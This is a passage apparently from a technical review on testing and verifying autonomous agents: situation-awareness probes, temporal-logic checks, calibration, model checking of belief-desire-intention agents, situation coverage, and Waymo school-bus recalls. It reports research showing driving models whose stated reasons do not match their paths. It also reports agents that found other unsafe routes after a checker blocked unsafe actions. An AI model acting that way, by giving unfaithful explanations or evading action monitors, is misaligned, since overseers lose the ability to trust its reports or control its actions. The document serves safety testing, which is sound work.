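The tester can then score each level of awareness separately. For perception, the tester scores whether the agent detected each object, and whether it located and identified the object accurately enough for the task.

Comprehension covers the beliefs an agent derives from what it perceives, such as "this vehicle will have to give way to me". The tester works out the correct belief from the ground truth and compares it with the agent's. If the agent is wrong, the tester can rerun its comprehension stage with the true objects as input. The error came from perception if it disappears and from comprehension if it remains.

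To check projection, the tester waits to see what happens. If the agent predicts that a pedestrian will stand still and she walks at 1.5 m/s, the prediction is wrong by 0.75 m after half a second and by 3 m after two seconds. Researchers usually report the error at the end of the period, here 3 m, and the average along the way, which is about 1.9 m if they check every half-second. Other people's reactions to the agent complicate the test. If a car predicts that a cyclist will pull out and slows down for her, she may wave it past, and the prediction will look false although it was reasonable.

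### Freezing the simulation

For people, the best-tested method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, hides the displays, and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Experts who know the full situation supply the correct answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should concern only what is relevant to the operator's awareness, and each answer should be easy to mark right or wrong.

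In the recommended procedure, as Moens and colleagues describe it, the first freeze comes at least three minutes into the run, and later ones follow every three to six minutes. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and has about 10 to 15 questions. Experimenters should hold at least two or three freezes per scenario and keep the scores for the different levels separate.

In 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, SAGAT detected the difference 85.5% of the time. This rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. A rival method that asks questions without stopping the task detected expected differences 64% of the time. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly did not agree with their SAGAT scores and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

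This record is good but has weaknesses. Moens and colleagues found evidence for SAGAT's validity only in a few reviews, though these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Detecting an expected difference also doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of studies in medicine, found mostly low-quality evidence for the method. Critics also object that the questions may change what the operator attends to. The available studies suggest that the freezes do not harm performance, but they do not establish whether awareness changes.

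Testing a machine avoids much of this difficulty. A tester can stop a simulated car and restart it from exactly the same state, and if the car's model is logged, the tester can read it instead of asking questions. A ten-minute run at ten cycles a second yields 6,000 complete snapshots, where a human operator might provide two or three partial ones. The tester must still decide which of the thousands of logged beliefs matter, and the calculations that set the accuracy requirement can guide this choice better than expert opinion alone.

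If the machine answers in language, the question becomes part of the model's input and can alter everything it does afterwards, so the tester should save the model's state, question a copy and discard the copy. The reason for hiding the displays still applies. If the model can see the camera images when asked "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", it may look for one because of the question. Its answer then shows what it can find when prompted, which may differ from what it was using to drive. Asking an open question first ("What is ahead?") and including questions about objects that are not there help to reveal this difference.

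### Checks over time

Comparing one frame at a time overlooks some errors that are obvious in sequence. Objects do not vanish and reappear, and cyclists do not turn into pedestrians. A *temporal logic* is a notation for stating such rules precisely enough for a program to check. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, designed for the output of perception systems, can refer to each object's identity, its class and the detector's confidence in it. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, use an extension of it to write a rule for consistent detection, which in slightly simplified form is:

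∀id₁ [ (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁)) → ⊖ ∃id₂ (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7) ]

The formula means that, for every object in the current frame (∀id₁), if the detector's confidence P in it is above 0.8 and (∧) it lies well inside the picture, then (→) the previous frame (⊖) contained an object (∃id₂) with the same identity and a confidence above 0.7. The condition "inside" exempts objects that have just entered from the edge. Adding "∧ C(id₂) = C(id₁)" to the last bracket would also require the object's class C to stay the same.

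Suppose the detector registers a car with 90% confidence in frames 1 to 5, loses it in frame 6 and finds it again in frame 7. The rule fails at frame 7 because the car was absent from the frame before. If the car never came back, the rule would not fail, since it applies only to objects in the current frame. To catch that case, the tester needs a second rule that checks the next frame. The original rule also fails when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the picture, even though the detector has made no mistake. A practical version therefore needs a further exception for objects that were hidden.

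Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a richer notation, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can also express spatial rules, such as requiring every three-dimensional box drawn around an object to contain at least one lidar point. They applied one rule, that an object must keep the class it is first given, to six frames from a public dataset, covering a fifth of a second. The rule failed in the third frame, when the detector relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. In the fifth frame, the object with the cyclist's number is labelled a pedestrian again, but its box is half as wide as before and almost exactly where a different pedestrian had been one frame earlier. This object was probably a pedestrian, correctly labelled but wrongly given the cyclist's number. When a rule fails, someone still has to find the cause of the inconsistency.

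A rule's confidence threshold also affects which errors it catches. The detector's confidence in the relabelled cyclist was only 0.65, so a rule that applies above 0.8 would have missed the error. A rule with no threshold will catch more errors but also raise more alarms. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing such a rule, for example by requiring the right class in four frames out of five.

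Such rules need no ground truth, so a tester can run them on every hour of driving a fleet has recorded. The log from Tempe would have failed a rule against class changes at the first change of label, 5.2 seconds before impact. But these rules test consistency rather than accuracy, so an agent that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in every frame passes, and one that later corrects that mistake fails. Checks over time are therefore an easy way to find suspicious stretches of a log, which the tester can then compare with the facts.

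### When the agent says how sure it is

Many beliefs come with a probability, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If an agent gives a pedestrian a 90% chance of staying on the kerb and she steps into the road, this may have been the one case in ten. The tester has to collect many predictions and compare the stated probabilities with how often the event occurred. An agent is *calibrated* if the two agree, for example if about 90% of the pedestrians it gives a 90% chance of staying on the kerb do stay there.

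Imagine 1,000 separate encounters with pedestrians waiting at the roadside:

| Predicted chance of staying on the kerb | Encounters | Pedestrian stayed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% |
| 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The gaps are 2, 1 and 4 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of encounters, is 2.7 points. Suppose the car slows down whenever it predicts a chance above 2% that someone will step out. In the 500 encounters in the last row, it predicts a 1% chance and keeps its speed. If that prediction were calibrated, about 5 of those people would have stepped out, but 25 did. As with the errors in distance, the small average hides the error that matters for safety, so the tester should check most closely the predictions near the threshold where the agent's action changes.

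Once the tester has found the gap, an engineer can correct it by making the software treat a stated 99% as 95%. The car will then slow down in all 500 cases. The correction holds only for conditions like those in the sample, and pedestrians outside a school may behave differently.

Calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. In the example, 836 of the 1,000 pedestrians stayed put. An agent that gave each of the 1,000 an 83.6% chance of staying put would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish careful pedestrians from careless ones. The tester also has to count encounters rather than frames, because 500 frames of one person waiting at the kerb are only one case.

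### Systems with no object list

Systems trained *end to end*, which turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, have no list of objects to log. Sifakis and Harel regard the resulting lack of explanation as a key barrier to using such systems where safety is critical. A tester can apply rules about objects and their classes only after extracting some beliefs from the system.

A tester can do this with a *probe*, a small program that predicts a fact about the scene from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The probe is often just a weighted sum. The tester might run the network through 10,000 simulated scenes, half of them with a pedestrian in the lane, record the activations, train the probe on 8,000 scenes and test it on the other 2,000. If the probe picks out the scenes with pedestrians far more often than chance, the activations contain information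 that distinguishes those scenes from the others.

That information may not be about pedestrians. If most of the pedestrians were on crosswalks, the probe may have learned to recognise crosswalks, so the tester also needs scenes with empty crosswalks and scenes with people elsewhere. A network can also carry information that has no effect on its driving. To check for an effect, the tester can change the activations so that the probe no longer registers a pedestrian and see whether the planned path changes. A failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because the network may encode it in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to extract.

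Some newer systems, called *vision-language-action models*, take camera images, write a description of the scene or a reason for their next action, and then produce a path. For example, a model might write that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. If these sentences were accurate reports of the beliefs behind the action, testing would be easier, because a tester could simply check them against the facts.

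Song and colleagues found reason to doubt this. Leaving the written reasoning out of training changed their models' planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the text about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. The reasoning may have mattered little partly because a language model, GPT-4.1, wrote it after being given the path the human driver went on to take, so the driving models learned from explanations of a known answer. The experiment also compared models trained in different ways, so it could not show whether the path a finished model chooses depends on what it has just written.

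### Do the stated reasons match the actions?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the written reasoning of four finished models changed the paths they produced. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. They then measured the average distance between the new path and the original. Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They compared the result with the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.

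The table gives the effect of rewriting the stated decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and of deleting the text, both as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the model's path ended on the side stated in its own unedited text.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Path matches stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | under 1% | 71 of 155 |
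| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | about 0 | 7% | too few cases |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text affected the path more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA still went the way it had stated in 66 of 74 cases, and in 187 of 202 on a second dataset. Its text and path may agree because both depend on something else, such as the driving instruction it receives. The text could then be a fairly good guide to where the car will go but reveal little about why. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more to the meaning of the text than any other model's did, yet it ended on the stated side less than half the time.

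Both measures have limits. The end of the path is a crude test of small movements, since a car that nudges right on a road that bends left may still finish to the left. A model may also be right to ignore false text. If someone changes its reasoning to say that the road is clear while the camera shows a pedestrian, the safe response is to disregard the text. The low figures in the first column therefore do not show that the models drive badly, but they do undermine the idea that a tester can learn what a model is acting on by reading its reasons.

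Manalu and colleagues also tested three of the models on edited scenes. They used an editing tool to replace the object that the model had named as its reason with a realistic background, then ran the model again. They started with 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5 alone, checked the edited images by hand, and discarded any with traces of the object, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. In the remaining cases, the new reasoning no longer treated the erased object as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. However, the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

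For a model like this, a tester learns more by editing the scene and watching the path than by reading the explanation. If removing a pedestrian from the images changes the path, she was affecting the model's choice. If the path stays the same, the model may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her and correctly classified her as out of the way. To distinguish between these cases, the tester has to place her where a safe driver would have to brake.

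## Proving that the agent acts safely on what it believes

An agent with an accurate model of its situation can still choose badly, as Uber's system did when it detected an imminent collision but held off braking. Running the agent in more situations will expose some such faults. If the agent is built in a certain way, engineers can also check every decision it could make under every combination of beliefs it could hold.

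In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) split the question of whether an autonomous system is correct into whether it makes only correct choices given what it believes and how accurate those beliefs are. Their method addresses the first part. It can show that a robot will never knowingly drive at a person, but not that the robot will detect the person.

### Beliefs, plans and model checking

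The method needs an agent whose reasons are explicit in its code. A *belief-desire-intention agent* stores beliefs about itself and its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). Its programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, a cruise-control agent might have a plan triggered by the goal of reaching the speed limit. The plan's condition would be that the agent believes the car can safely accelerate, and its only step would be to accelerate.

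Such an agent usually makes only the high-level decisions and leaves steering or thrust to conventional controllers. A software layer between them turns measurements into beliefs. For example, a fuel pressure of 65.3 might become "this thruster is working". The measurements can take infinitely many values, but ten yes-or-no beliefs have only 1,024 combinations.

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests every run against a requirement. If a run breaks the requirement, the checker returns it as a counterexample. Most model checkers work on a simplified description of the system, but the group's tool, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's actual code. Whenever the agent checks for new information, the tool supplies one combination of beliefs and later goes back to try the others, so it doesn't need a model of how the outside world behaves.

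### Reading the formula

An ordinary safety requirement has the form □¬bad. The box □ means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not", and "bad" stands for a description of the danger, such as "the robot is driving towards a person". Proving this would require a model of the robot, the floor and the person. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace it with:

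□B¬bad

B means "the agent believes that", so the formula means that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad holds.

The position of ¬ matters because □¬B bad means only that the agent never believes that something bad holds, so an agent with no beliefs would satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their own formula in this weaker way. A robot that has lost its sensors may have no belief that anyone is in danger, so a requirement should make the robot stop unless it believes that it is safe to move.

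### Eight belief states

Consider a robot that carries goods across a factory floor. It has three beliefs, each either yes or no: whether the path is clear, whether a human is near and whether its sensor is healthy. On every cycle it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If a human is near, stop.
2. If the path is clear, drive.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The requirement is that the robot drives only when it believes that the path is clear, no human is near and the sensor is healthy. With A for "the agent performs the action" and → for "only if", this is:

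□(A drive → (B clear ∧ B¬human ∧ B healthy))

| State | Path clear | Human near | Sensor healthy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | drive |
| 2 | yes | no | no | **drive** |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | stop |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | stop |
| 5 | no | no | yes | stop |
| 6 | no | no | no | stop |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | stop |
| 8 | no | yes | no | stop |

State 2 breaks the requirement. A failed sensor could easily produce this state, because a sensor that returns nothing shows no obstacle and no person, but testers who never disable the sensor will miss it. Changing rule 2 to "If the path is clear and the sensor is healthy, drive" fixes this. In state 2, the robot then moves on to rule 3 and stops.

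A robot that always stopped would also pass this check, so engineers add requirements that something good eventually happens, written with ◊ ("at some future moment"). For example, they might require that the robot eventually drives if state 1 persists.

Eight rows are enough only because the robot applies its rules on every cycle. Suppose rule 2 instead started a plan, "drive to the next bay", and the robot did not check its rules again until it arrived. The checker would then also have to follow the order of events and track whether the robot was moving, which makes 16 combinations. It would find a run in which the robot sets off in state 1, a person approaches, and the robot keeps going. The repaired rule does not prevent this, so the programmer would have to make the robot recheck its beliefs while it drives.

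### Satellites, lorries and aircraft

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a program for satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster, so the agent could switch lines if one burst.

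With thruster failures excluded, the checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds. It proved that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, provided it always received a plan when it asked for one and always believed it had arrived after carrying it out. When any of the three thrusters could fail, the researchers checked a weaker claim, that the satellite would eventually believe either that it was in position or that a thruster was broken. This check explored 16,609 states and took 79 minutes. Checking a stronger claim, that the satellite would repair the fault and reach its position, was feasible only when a single thruster could fail.

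Model checking exposed errors that the earlier tests had missed. The program had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or that broke again after a repair. Fisher and colleagues also describe a satellite that received an order to move elsewhere while recovering from a fuel leak and tried to go to two places at once. These errors depend on the order in which information arrives, and a model checker varies that order systematically.

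The number of possible states limits what engineers can check. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues studied convoys in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. They proved, among other things, that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed. The checks on a single agent took about 12 hours, and checking a whole convoy this way was infeasible. For the convoy, they built a simpler model by hand that had a leader and three other vehicles. It kept the timing of events but left out the agents' reasoning. A different tool checked each of its properties in under 3 seconds.

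They also had to leave two procedures out of the verified code, because the checker could not verify any property with them included. A convoy on a real road would need both, one to keep it safe during a temporary communication delay and the other to break it up when the delay is too serious.

Someone also has to write the requirements that the agent is checked against. Fisher and colleagues checked an unmanned aircraft's agent against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. One requires an aircraft meeting another head-on to turn right, and another requires it to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. These rules seem to conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formal version of the second rule avoids the conflict by covering only turns made for navigation, a limit that the quoted rule does not state. The full rules run to about 15,000 words,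 and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that formalising all of them would not be practical. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this kind of check as necessary but not sufficient.

### What the proof leaves out

A very small agent shows the gaps clearly. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe an inspection robot for nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified software steers it, while a separate belief-desire-intention agent can override that software and stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan: when it acquires the belief "too close", it sends the stop command and adds the belief "stopped". The checker proved:

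□(B too_close → ◊B stopped)

This proof does not show that the agent's beliefs are true. The agent adds "stopped" to its beliefs because it has sent the command, so a robot with failed brakes would satisfy the formula while still rolling. The formula also sets no deadline. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but the checker cannot express time limits, so the formula uses "eventually" instead.

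The proof also does not cover the translation from sensor data to beliefs. A few lines of code add the belief "too close" when the shortest lidar reading falls below 0.05 m, but the checker bypassed those lines and supplied the beliefs directly. If a programmer had used the wrong units there, the proof would still hold and the robot might hit the wall. Engineers need separate evidence for this step, such as a perception contract.

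The beliefs an agent can hold may not cover a danger it faces. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping does not guarantee safety if the robot stops near a hazard. Their agent has no belief about radiation, for example, so no plan or requirement can refer to it. A programmer can add such a belief only after thinking of the hazard, and adding it doubles the number of combinations of beliefs.

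Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they also tested the complete robot. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into its path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

The crash in Tempe illustrates these gaps. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software did not believe a collision was imminent, so it would have met a requirement to brake whenever it held that belief. It then came to believe a collision was imminent but paused braking for one second, which would have broken the requirement. The method could therefore have caught the pause, but not the false predictions that came before it.

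### Why the authors accept the gaps

Fisher and colleagues reply that nobody can model the real world precisely, so any proof about what will happen there depends on assumptions that may be hard to find in the model. A proof about the agent's choices is feasible even in an open environment, because outside events can affect the agent only through its beliefs, which have a finite number of combinations. They also compare the agent to a pilot. Safety analyses usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can check whether an agent will try to do so.

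This defends the method well as a test of decisions, but covering every combination of beliefs does not cover every danger. The factory robot may believe its path is clear and drive under a load hanging from a crane, in a state the checker has approved.

The method can support conclusions about the world if engineers add explicit assumptions. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a survivor. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it has seen her, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors work correctly and she stays still, it follows that the robot will find her. The proof fails if she can move, because she could keep leaving the square the robot is about to search. Engineers can test each of these assumptions separately or monitor it during operation.

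Researchers can also combine a proof about the agent with a proof about the physical system it controls. Loos and colleagues proved that cars obeying certain rules about distance and braking do not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with extra goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The collision proof also requires the car to brake when the distance is not safe. The agent has a plan for braking, but the property Dennis and colleagues report covers only acceleration. The combined argument also depends on calculating the safe distance correctly. If a programmer forgot the reaction time, a car travelling at 15 m/s with a half-second delay would follow at least 7.5 m too closely, and the proof about the agent would still hold.

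### Learned policies and language models

A neural network has no written plans to check, so one solution is to run it under a verified supervisor, as in *Safe-ROS*. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a belief-desire-intention agent for a system's top-level decisions, partly because engineers can check the same code that will run.

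Researchers can check a learned policy directly in very small worlds. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each situation to a language model in words, recorded the action it chose, worked out which situations could follow, and repeated this until no new ones appeared. A model checker then calculated the exact probability of failure. Because each prompt gives the true state, this tests the language model's decisions separately from its perception.

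One task was to cross a slippery grid of 16 squares without falling through a hole. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained specifically for the task. The fifth met the safety requirement by never falling in, but it could not finish the task. The goal was six moves from the start, and the checker found only four situations that the model could reach. The language models were small and ran on one computer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

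The method requires a complete model of the environment, which the belief-desire-intention approach was designed to do without. The language model must also give the same answer to the same prompt every time and choose without any memory of earlier steps. But a working software agent carries a long history of messages and results, and almost any change to that history could alter its choice. Even with 17 situations, checking one model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours.

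Other researchers leave the language model unverified and check its actions against formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into such rules, and a separate program then permits or refuses each action. *AgentSPEX* (2026) has developers write an agent's workflow as explicit steps, so tools can check the order of the steps and what each one needs. Its demonstration covers one module, which extracts a citation.

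Rules about actions still depend on beliefs. Suppose a rule forbids sending sensitive files outside the company, and classifiers give a 30% chance that a file is sensitive and a 40% chance that the address is external. If the two are independent, the chance of a violation is 12%, but if sensitive files usually go to external addresses, it could be as high as 30%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a method that does not assume independence, so in this example it would have to allow for a 30% chance.

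Translating rules into a formal language is another weak point, because an agent that provably obeys a mistranslated rule may still do what the original rule forbids. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figure may differ for other formal languages.

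Approving actions one at a time also does not make a whole plan safe. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. No other group had replicated that result, and the agents handled only transactions like those in customer service, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

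## Choosing test situations when they cannot all be listed

A test shows how an agent behaves in the situation tested. In an open environment, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible situations and may never think of the dangerous ones. Software engineers usually decide whether they have tested enough by measuring how much of the program, or of its written requirements, their tests cover. Both measures can reach 100% while a whole kind of situation remains untested.

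### What code and requirements leave out

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's instructions that at least one test has run. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, consider a robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three conditions will run every instruction that deals with weather, but they won't reveal that the software has no sensible plan for snow, because the program has no instructions about snow that could show up as untested. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, since a test with a single image can run every line of the network's code.

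*Requirements coverage* is the share of the written requirements that the tests have checked. If no requirement mentions snow, no test based on the requirements will include it. Alexander and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that swerves off a road to avoid a pile-up and steers onto what its software treats as grass. The grass is under snow, so the wheels lose their grip and the robot slides towards a crowd of children, even though it may have met every written requirement.

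Programmers and testers also tend to share assumptions, so the tests may leave out the same situations that the program fails to handle. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest describing the surroundings separately from the software, by listing kinds of ground, weather and road user. Someone listing ground surfaces will probably include snow, even if nobody on the project has thought about how it affects the robot's steering. This makes a shared oversight less likely but doesn't rule it out.

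### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The standard ISO 21448 deals with harm from vehicles whose parts all work as designed. It sorts situations into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them.

| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know of the situation | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Developers do not know of it | Area 4 | Area 3 |

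Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They shrink area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may go. They shrink area 3 by discovering situations in it, which moves those situations into area 2, where developers can address them. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, so developers need statistical methods to estimate the probability of meeting a situation in it.

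Restricting where and when an agent operates can reduce risk sooner than redesigning it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo was developing a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, as NHTSA noted when it acknowledged the recall. The software could still make the same mistake, but the cars were less likely to encounter a flooded road.

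Situations can also move the other way. A software change can make the agent unsafe in a situation it used to handle well, and the developers will keep believing the situation is in area 1 until they retest it.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

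The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the path. In terms of Endsley's three levels, the car had perceived the bus but misinterpreted how it had to respond.

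Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

A stopped school bus is an obvious situation to test, so listing more situations would not necessarily have helped. This software would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped, but keeping the bus in place for another minute might have exposed the fault.

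The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The false belief came from a person, so to find such a failure in advance, testers would have had to treat the assistant's answer as part of the situation and include wrong answers in their tests.

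*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides at the start and end of the school day, which would have removed most school buses from the cars' operational design domain. NHTSA later opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The cause of the later incidents has not been established, and the January case suggests that there may be more than one cause.

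### From factors to boxes

*Situation coverage* measures how much of a defined space of situations the tests have exercised. Alexander and colleagues show how to build such a measure for a simulated car that drives through junctions.

The tester begins by naming the factors that make one situation different from another. In one example, these are the shape of the junction and the kind of road user the car meets there.

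Next, the tester divides each factor into a manageable number of values. Real roads can meet at any angle, but the example allows only four directions. Each direction either has a road or does not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 shapes, or 15 without the one that has no roads. The road users are a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian.

The tester then counts the combinations, here 15 × 4 = 60, and chooses a criterion, which is the rule for when the tests are complete. Requiring each value to occur at least once means covering 15 + 4 = 19 values, which 15 tests can do. But those tests might include a lorry at only one shape of junction. Requiring every road user at every shape means covering all 60 combinations, which takes at least 60 encounters.

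Testers also have to decide when to tick a box. If they tick it whenever the map contains a crossroads and a lorry, the car may never meet the lorry. Alexander and colleagues prefer to tick the box during the run, and only if the car had to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule involving the lorry. In the school-bus case, a similar condition could have been that the car had to wait until the bus withdrew its stop arm.

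Each box rests on the assumption that the agent will either fail in the same way in every situation the box contains or fail in none of them. This assumption is often false. Suppose the car's software ignores the length of lorries, so the car cuts in behind a lorry before the trailer has cleared the junction. The fault appears only if the two vehicles arrive from certain directions at certain times. The 60 boxes don't specify directions or times, so a tester could tick them all without seeing the fault. Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each box perhaps ten times with different details, and using situation coverage alongside other measures.

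### Pairs instead of full combinations

With more factors, the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulated run, trying each once would take more than 18 years of computing time, and an eleventh factor would raise that to 93 years. Every change to the software would in principle require repeating all the runs. Many computers can share the work, but a real street has far more than ten factors.

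A common compromise is to cover all pairs, so that for every two factors, each value of one occurs with each value of the other in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two factors alone require that many, and known constructions use fewer than 50.

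The woman in the Tempe crash was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. If the test factors had included where a person crosses and what the person has with them, covering every pair of values would have required a test of that combination. Covering each value once could have missed it, with one test of someone without a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk and another of someone pushing a bicycle over a crosswalk.

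Testing every pair of values can miss a failure that needs three particular values. Three factors with five values each have 125 combinations, and 50 tests can include at most 50 of them. Dangerous encounters often depend on at least three factors. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car struck her, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, as quoted by Blad, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Whether a car can avoid such a collision depends on the child's speed, the SUV's position and the car's speed.

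Covering all triples for the ten factors would take at least 125 tests, which is still feasible. Testers can require triples for the factors they consider most dangerous and pairs for the rest. But these criteria only cover combinations of values that someone has listed, so they won't require a test with snow if nobody listed it.

### Does coverage find more faults?

The evidence so far is disappointing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared situation coverage with random testing on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road network. The three factors were the distances from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Dividing each into six levels gave 216 boxes. A program generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty box. The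 random method had the same computing time but ran every map it generated.

To compare the two methods, Hawkins and Alexander planted seven faults in the car's software, such as halving the range at which it looked for road markings. They ran each map once with each fault and repeated the experiment five times. The coverage method filled about 80% of the boxes and the random method about 36%, but both found all seven faults. On average, each map revealed 5.05 faults with the coverage method and 4.50 with the random one. In a further experiment, the share of boxes filled accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed a fault.

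The experiment was very unlikely to show a large advantage. Hawkins and Alexander chose faults that were easy to trigger, because about a third of runs contained an accident even without a planted fault, and these accidents would have hidden the effects of subtler faults. A fairer test would use a car that has fewer accidents of its own and planted faults that are triggered less often. The choice of factors may also matter, since dividing distances into ranges produces less varied situations than changing the road users or weather would.

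In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) repeated the comparison in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The test car met another vehicle at a T-junction in one of 12 arrangements of starting points and destinations. Eight weather and road conditions had six levels each, giving 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million, possible situations. Their program counted how often it had used each value and favoured those used less often. Each method had 100 runs per condition.

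| Software | Crashes, coverage method | Crashes, random method |
|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 30 | 30 |
| Car reacts only to detections with at least 95% confidence | 58 | 69 |
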